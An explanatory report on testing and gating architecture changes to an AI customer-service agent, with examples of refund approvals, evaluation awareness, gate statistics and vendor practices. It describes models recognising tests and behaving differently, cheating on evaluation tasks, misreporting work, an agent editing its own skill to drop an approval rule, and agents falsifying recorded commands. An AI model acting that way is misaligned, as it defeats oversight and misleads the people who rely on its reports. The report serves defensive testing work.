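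Giving the shadow agent read-only credentials is safer than blocking a list of tools by name, since a new tool or a shell may offer another way to reach the money. The shadow agent also must not send anything to the supervisor, or the supervisor will receive every request twice.

### Releasing to a few customers first

In a gradual release, a small share of users gets the new version, and the share grows as long as the results stay acceptable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, then to all paying subscribers over the following days. It also required its models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

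The shop might start by giving the new version to 5% of its customers, chosen at random. It should assign versions by customer rather than by conversation, so that someone who writes twice doesn't get two different ones. A conversation should also stay on the version it started with.

Before the release, the team decides which events will automatically return all users to the old version. One confirmed unapproved payment could be enough. For more common problems, such as unnecessary refusals, the trigger should compare the new and old versions over the same hours, using a statistical method that allows repeated checks. Comparing this week with last week is less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during a single deployment than from one deployment to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

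A gradual release gives a small business little data. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a week and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version handles 50. If the success rate falls from 90% to 80%, the shop needs about 140 conversations on the new version for a 90% chance of detecting the drop, which takes almost three weeks. Only about two refunds above 200 euros would reach the new version each week. If the new version skipped the approval for one in ten of these refunds, the chance of seeing no violation in four weeks would be about 43% (0.9⁸). A simulation with hundreds of invented refunds of this size is much more likely to reveal the fault. The gradual release mainly limits how many customers encounter a fault that the earlier tests missed.

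Automatic rollback also needs a signal that arrives quickly. A program can compare payments with approvals every hour, but the team can't rely on complaints because customers seldom report receiving money they weren't owed. Rolling back doesn't recover that money. It also leaves behind case notes that the new version wrote and open conversations that mention tools the old version doesn't have, so the team should test the rollback in advance.

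### Choosing a method for each move

| Method | Cost | Realism | Risk to users | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded runs | Very low | Real inputs, but only along the recorded route | None with test copies of tools | Good for repairs inside a tool; poor for new skills, merged tools and sub-agents |
| Simulated customers | One full conversation per test | Moderate; depends on the scripts | None | Useful for all five moves |
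| Real conversations with simulated tools | High at first, then moderate | High for requests, lower for tools | None, apart from privacy | Good for skills and merged tools after converting the history; weak for code execution |
| Ablation | Multiplies the cost of the chosen setting | Same as the chosen setting | Same as the chosen setting | Best when a move changes several things, such as folding a sub-agent back in |
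| Shadow running | About twice the usual model cost | High until the first blocked action | Low if the blocks hold | Good for the choice of a skill or tool; poor for sub-agents with many actions; code execution needs read-only credentials |
| Gradual release | Low for testing, possibly high for mistakes | Full | Real, but limited to a few | Useful for all five moves after other tests; poor at finding rare faults |

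### Tests that differ from the product

The agent in a test may differ from the one customers get. Anthropic's staff missed the stale-session fault in Claude Code partly because experiments in their own version hid it. OpenAI left out the standard developer prompt that its products include when it measured how often Astra misreports its work, so those results describe the model more than the product. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness, and believes that prompts in the test harness can influence such rates. The shop should test the exact version it plans to release, with the same prompts, settings and permissions, and change only the addresses and keys that give access to real money.

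The model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. An agent that suspects a test might ask for approval more carefully than it would with a real customer, so a measured compliance rate of 97%, for example, would be higher than the rate in real use.

Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues used a separate session of GPT-5.2 to classify whether transcripts came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional evaluations as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations simulated from production traffic.

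Models can sometimes recognise a test even when it is built from production traffic. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original runs, which came from several models. On tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but a model can also recognise a test without writing it down.

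Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, than in GPT-6 Astra.

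Some of this distortion should cancel out when two harnesses use the same model, because the model can recognise the test in both. But an architecture change can make a test easier to recognise. A main agent reads the customer's whole untidy conversation, while a refund sub-agent may receive only "Decide whether order 1182 qualifies for a refund of 260 euros", which looks like an exam question. To check for this, the shop can mix real and test transcripts from both versions and ask a fresh session of the model to identify the tests. If the sub-agent's tests are much easier to identify, its better record on approvals may not carry over to real customers.

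## What does a working release gate look like, and does it catch regressions?

Someone has to decide from the test results whether to release a change, so a release gate needs a record of exactly which version the team tested, a rule for making the decision, a person responsible for it, and a way to roll back the change. Cloud companies have published detailed advice on these parts, but there is much less evidence on how many regressions a whole gate catches.

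### From proposal to release

A complete gate takes a change through seven steps:

1. The team records the full configuration of the current version and the proposed one.
2. The developer writes down what the change should alter and what must stay the same.
3. The team assigns a risk level.
4. It runs the tests due at that level on both versions.
5. A rule fixed in advance turns the results into a decision to ship, wait or withdraw.
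6. A named person approves the release.
7. The new version goes live while the old one stays ready to return.

For the first step, Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record of the harness. At release, it lists the exact version, the model used in each role and the settings of all eight harness components. It also states which parts may and may not change afterwards, and who can authorise a change. For each run, it adds the starting configuration, any material changes, and the final configuration and outcome. The entry for a change includes the old and new values, who requested and authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. If nothing can change after release and nobody overrides a setting, the starting record is a copy of the release record.

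The record has to be specific. An entry like "supports MCP" doesn't show which actions the agent can take, so Gertler and colleagues ask for the list of enabled tools with their versioned schemas. They also recommend generating the record from the configuration, because a record maintained by hand soon goes out of date.

Even an accurate record can describe a version that customers never get. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (October 2026) warns that portal users, deployment pipelines and security software may all change settings, so a team has to decide who owns each setting. Microsoft's platform sends traffic to the latest version by default, so a developer who creates a candidate for testing can accidentally release it to customers. The team should pin traffic to the live version before creating the candidate, record the candidate's version number once,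 and promote that version. If the team requests "the latest version" after testing instead, it may release a newer one that nobody tested.

### Risk levels by effect

It is better to sort changes by who can act after the change, on what, and whether anyone can undo the result than by the number of edited lines. A line count would put the refund rule in the wrong group, because moving it takes one sentence, while a rewrite of the shop's advice on coffee beans might take three hundred lines and do no harm. No source sets out the levels below in this form. They combine the OCC's attention to authority and reversibility with the broad view of material changes in Gertler and colleagues and the vendors' testing advice.

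| Level | What a mistake could do | Example at the shop | Tests due | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Produce a poor answer that the agent can correct | New skill on choosing coffee beans | Tests of the changed part and about 20 conversations | Another developer |
| Medium | Change records or delay customers, but staff can put it right | Merging the tools for changing delivery addresses | Full suite on both versions, with traces and costs | The agent's technical owner |
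| High | Move money, expose personal data, widen permissions or weaken a check | Moving the approval rule; replacing the refund tool with a shell | Full suite, many repeats of critical cases, then a gradual release | The person responsible for the affected rule |

A change's risk level should reflect the worst mistake it could plausibly cause, even if its author expects no effect. Changes to the tests, the thresholds or the record should also be rated high-risk, because they can let harmful changes through.

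Anthropic's Claude Code team makes a similar distinction. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the team still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers". New features go to Anthropic employees first. These practices concern code review and don't show that the team sorts architecture changes by their effect on users.

### The refund rule at the gate

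Suppose a developer proposes moving the approval rule from the shop's system prompt into the refund skill. The record shows one sentence moved from the prompt to the skill and a new line in the skill's description. The model, tools and permissions stay the same. The developer states that the prompt should get shorter. Payments above 200 euros must still wait for a supervisor's approval, and smaller refunds must not start waiting for it. The agent can pay money that the shop may never recover, so the change gets the high level.

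The team runs 400 general conversations on both versions. Fifteen go from pass to fail and thirteen from fail to pass, a net loss of half a percentage point. The lower confidence bound on the difference is −2.7 points, so the change passes a gate with a 5-point margin. A separate set has 60 conversations in which the customer reports an expensive broken item without using the word "refund". The skill loads in 51 of them. In six of the other nine, the agent pays without approval. A single unapproved payment stops the release, so the team sends the change back even though it passed on the general conversations.

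The developer puts the sentence back into the prompt and leaves only the procedure for contacting a supervisor in the skill. This new candidate gets its own version number and needs new critical cases, because the developer has read the old failures and may have written the repair to fit them. Suppose it makes no unapproved payments in 300 new runs. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The head of customer service, who is responsible for the refund rule, decides that 1% is too high and asks for a check in the refund tool's code as well. The gate needs a named approver with authority over the rule as well as the file, because deciding what failure rate is acceptable is not a statistical question.

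The third candidate passes and goes to a small share of customers first. The old version stays available, and the team will move everyone back to it after one confirmed unapproved payment. The team has already tried this rollback on a test copy, including with conversations that the new version had started.

### A gate that made 38 decisions

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate in regular use. It controlled releases of an assistant for marketing data in which eight specialised agents worked together on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistant was still in internal testing. Over four weeks in which the team made more than 20 releases, the gate evaluated it 38 times on five measures:

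| Measure | Needed to pass | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected problem | at least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept across several research questions | at least 90% | always 100% |
| Response time that 95% of tests stay within | under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage: answers that cite a source where the task needs one | at least 80% | 50–100% |

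If all five measures pass, the verdict is PROMOTE. If a measure narrowly misses its target, the verdict is HOLD, and people investigate. If a measure falls below 70% of its target, the verdict is ROLLBACK. For evidence coverage, that threshold is 56%.

The gate promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50%. Maiorano recalculated the decisions and found that the gate would have promoted both builds without the evidence coverage measure, while removing the safety measure would not have changed any decision. A gate that checked only task success and response time would also have missed both failures, since task success was 100% in both runs. This is good evidence for checking more than whether a task appears complete.

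The study is weaker evidence that the gate catches regressions. The blocked builds were the first in the series, so the study has no earlier run to compare them with, although traces from before the study had evidence coverage of 88% to 95%. The only severe failures in the comparison are the two that the full gate rolled back, so the full gate could not miss one. Maiorano also reports that no promoted build led to a later rollback, but that result depends on the same gate's decisions. The assistant had no outside customers whose complaints might have revealed a regression that the gate missed.

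The thresholds also allowed large regressions. Between two consecutive runs of 106 tests, failures rose from three to nine, and the gate promoted both builds. The rise may have been noise, because the next run had four failures. But a real regression of that size would also have passed, because the gate compared each build with a fixed threshold, not with the previous build. Task success was usually near 98%, so a build could have dropped 17 percentage points and still shipped. The safety threshold would be too loose for the shop, because a build that made one unapproved payment in 20 tests would still meet it.

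Maiorano checked the gate's verdicts on individual tests against human judgement. Two people read 60 responses, of which the gate had rejected 20, without seeing its verdicts. One agreed with the gate in 67% of cases and the other in 63%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17 for one reader and 0.00 for the other. Much of the disagreement arose because 16 of the 20 rejections were for slow responses, and a reader can't see slowness in a text. But a language model judge also rejected nine of the 40 responses that the gate had accepted. Some of these broke off early, and others named product features that don't exist.

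The test suite grew from 59 to 133 questions during the study, partly because the team added questions about failures in internal use. Task success declined slightly over the same period. Maiorano attributes this to harder questions and argues that task success would have held steady or risen if the team had been writing questions for the assistant to pass. That is plausible, but without a fixed set of questions in every run, nobody can tell whether the test got harder or the assistant got worse. The gate was at least quick to run, with a median time of just under seven minutes and about six more seconds for each extra question.

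A team should test the gate itself for mistakes. Maiorano's simplified example code, for instance, treats a low value as bad for all five measures, including response time. Taken literally, it would roll back a build that answers in 8 seconds and promote one that takes 20. The recorded decisions show that the real gate did not do this. A team can find such mistakes by giving its gate one version that should clearly pass and several that should clearly fail.

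### A 402-line agent taken apart

The best-known public example of testing a refactor step by step is an Anthropic workshop from May 2026. Participants take over StockPilot, a fictional inventory agent with 402 lines of instructions, and split its work between tools, skills and sub-agents. They run the tests after every change to see which results change. Anthropic's description of the workshop doesn't include scores.

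According to Claude briefs' *Agent Decomposition* (2026), a set of notes on the recording, the agent had twelve custom tools and three sub-agents wrapped as tools before the refactor. Afterward, it had a 15-line prompt, three basic tools (shell, read and write) and one sub-agent for forecasting, which benefits from a separate context. The score rose from 62% in a live run to a peak of 92%.

AI Learning's *Tool, Skill, or Subagent?* instead reports that the original agent scored 83% and that the 62% came midway, after the prompt had shrunk but before the skills were in place. The two accounts are consistent if 83% was an older score that the presenter still believed and the unchanged agent scored 62% live. That is the likelier reading, and an independent rerun of the original agent also scored well below 83%.

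The difference between the two baselines matters because the suite had only twelve tasks. A rise from 83% to 92% means passing eleven tasks instead of ten, while a rise from 62% to 92% is a gain of three or four tasks. No whole number of tasks out of twelve gives 62%, so the suite may have given half marks or run some tasks more than once. Even if four tasks went from fail to pass and none went from pass to fail, chance would produce a split that one-sided 12.5% of the time. A score of eleven out of twelve is also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 62%.

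The workshop also used the same tasks to diagnose the agent and to measure its improvement. Each repair responded to failures in the suite, so the final score probably overstates how well the agent would do on new tasks. Still, the refactored agent could do most of this work with far fewer instructions and tools. Relying on old scores can be misleading, because a team that compared the new agent with a remembered 83% would have misjudged the refactor by about 20 points.

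*The Structure Is The Intelligence*, a newsletter article, reports the independent rerun on the same twelve tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent scored 71% originally and 100% after the author moved its policies into five skill files. The article attributes the improvement to the end of confusion between policies. But in this version the harness inserted all five files into the prompt at the start of every task, so the gain can't come from hiding irrelevant rules. Clearer organisation or new wording may have helped, and so may luck, since each score comes from a single run.

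The score later fell to 92% because the agent saved one task's output in a folder that the grading program didn't read. It fell again, to 75%, after the author switched from an intermediary service to a direct connection to Anthropic. The forecasting tool still had the intermediary's address written into its code, so its requests failed. The agent then worked out the forecasts itself, which hid the problem. Losing two more tasks out of twelve could easily be chance, but token use on the daily stock check also rose from about 103,000 to 232,000, then fell to 124,000 after a one-line fix. The token count and the trace identified the fault more convincingly than the score did.

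Nobody had changed the agent's prompt, skills or model before that drop, so a gate that runs only when someone edits the instructions would have missed it. The rerun also suggests that a refactor can make testing cheaper. One pass through the suite cost $8.97 with the original agent and $0.43 with the final one.

### What the vendors recommend

Anthropic, AWS and Microsoft all advise companies to block a release that fails its tests, but their gates differ in what triggers them and who decides. *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (November 2026) gives Microsoft's most complete description of its gate.

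| | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the gate | A change to the instruction file, skills or hooks; also a nightly schedule | Every code or configuration change | A schedule or a quality alert |
| Main tests | 20 to 50 real tasks | Four layers, from single components to shadow tests | Regression tests kept apart from those used to improve the agent |
| What blocks a release | Any failed test in the example; a team may set a lower threshold | A failure at any layer | A missed quality floor, a failed critical check, or excess cost or delay |
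| Who decides | The team that owns the change | A separate AWS practice covers expert validation and business approval | An engineer reviews the change and a person approves the release |

AWS recommends running the full test suite on every commit, so the tests don't vary with the risk of the change. This is affordable for tests with scripted model responses but expensive for tests that run whole conversations. Shadow tests also need enough live traffic to be useful.

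Anthropic's version is the easiest to copy because the complete script is public. The merge check enforces the threshold, and the logs let a team compare runs over time. Anthropic's workshop *Eval-driven agent development* ends with a smaller version, an automatic gate of ten test cases. Ten cases will stop a change that breaks a central function. But if a change breaks a random 5% of requests, all ten will still pass about 60% of the time. With 50 cases, this falls to about 8%.

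Microsoft goes furthest in automating the proposals. When quality drops, the first step is to check whether a tool is failing, customers are asking for something new, or someone has changed the grader, since a new prompt would fix none of these. If the configuration is at fault, a program called Agent Optimizer uses recorded conversations with human-reviewed labels to search for better instructions, skills, tool descriptions and models. The best candidate becomes a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer reviews before it takes effect. It must then pass the separate regression tests.

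Microsoft's procedure replaces the baseline after every promotion, so a team should also keep a fixed reference version to catch small losses that add up. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that the optimiser was still in preview in November.

Customers have to supply much of Microsoft's gate themselves: the isolated test tools, the reviewed labels, the script with the release rule and the routing for a gradual release. These parts determine whether the gate would detect an unapproved refund, and the optimiser can't make up for weaknesses in them.

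None of these guides reports how many regressions its gate has caught. To find out, Anthropic recommends counting the regressions that tests catch before release and those that turn up in production. A team that did this for a year would learn more about its own gate than it could from any vendor's guide. The April 2026 problems in Claude Code count among the regressions found in production.

### How gates fail

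A release gate is most likely to fail because developers gradually fit the agent to the tests, until the suite mostly contains problems the agent has already solved. Keeping some cases hidden slows this down but doesn't prevent it, because developers learn a little about the hidden cases from each verdict. An optimiser makes the problem worse by producing many candidates. If each harmful candidate has a 5% chance of passing and the optimiser submits twenty, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming independent results. The team should limit how many candidates reach the hidden tests and replace those tests regularly.

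Strict gates can block harmless changes. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks, the agent passes each one 98% of the time, and every task must pass. A change with no effect then fails the gate in 45% of attempts. Developers will soon rerun the gate until it passes or ask someone to override it. A better rule requires a perfect record only on critical cases and compares results on the rest with a fresh run of the old version. Overrides should stay possible for emergencies, but the gate should record who allowed each one, why, and whether the release later caused trouble. Maiorano's gate never issued a HOLD, so that study can't show how people respond to one.

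Approval can also become a formality, because reviewers have less time for each change as agents write more of them. According to Willison, Claude Tag, an AI tool that works through the chat service Slack, now lands 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests. Risk levels help by reserving reviewers' attention for changes that can move money or weaken a check.

Other changes never reach the gate. Microsoft's skohlmeier (2026) points out in *Generally Available* that after a release, providers update models, retrieval systems drift and customers bring new kinds of request. Nightly tests catch some of these changes. The test set-up can also leave out the part of the agent that changed. Claude Code has an option that makes automated runs start faster by skipping the instruction file, skills and hooks. Anthropic warns teams not to use it in the gate, because the suite would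 then test an agent without the configuration under review.

Agents that edit their own skills are the hardest case, because their behaviour can change between releases without anyone proposing a change. Suppose the shop lets its agent save lessons in the refund skill. After a week in which supervisors approved every refund for a broken coffee machine, the agent adds a note that these refunds no longer need to wait for approval. The skill now differs from the version that was tested, but the release number hasn't changed.

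Automatic tests can screen these edits, but the full suite in the system by Yi and colleagues missed 11% of harmful ones. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten harmful edits gets through is about 69%. This may be acceptable for low-risk skills. For the refund skill, the shop can let the agent write its lesson into a draft, which then goes through the same gate as a developer's change.

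A written ban on editing the live skill isn't enough. Gertler and colleagues want file permissions or similar controls to protect the parts that may not change, and a log of changes that the agent can't write to. Even a protected log may contain false entries. They cite an independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they had run. About 7% of the transcripts the investigation examined were false in places, though only in small ways. A gate that reads traces therefore needs some evidence that the agent can't alter. For refunds, the shop can compare the traces with the payment company's list of payments.
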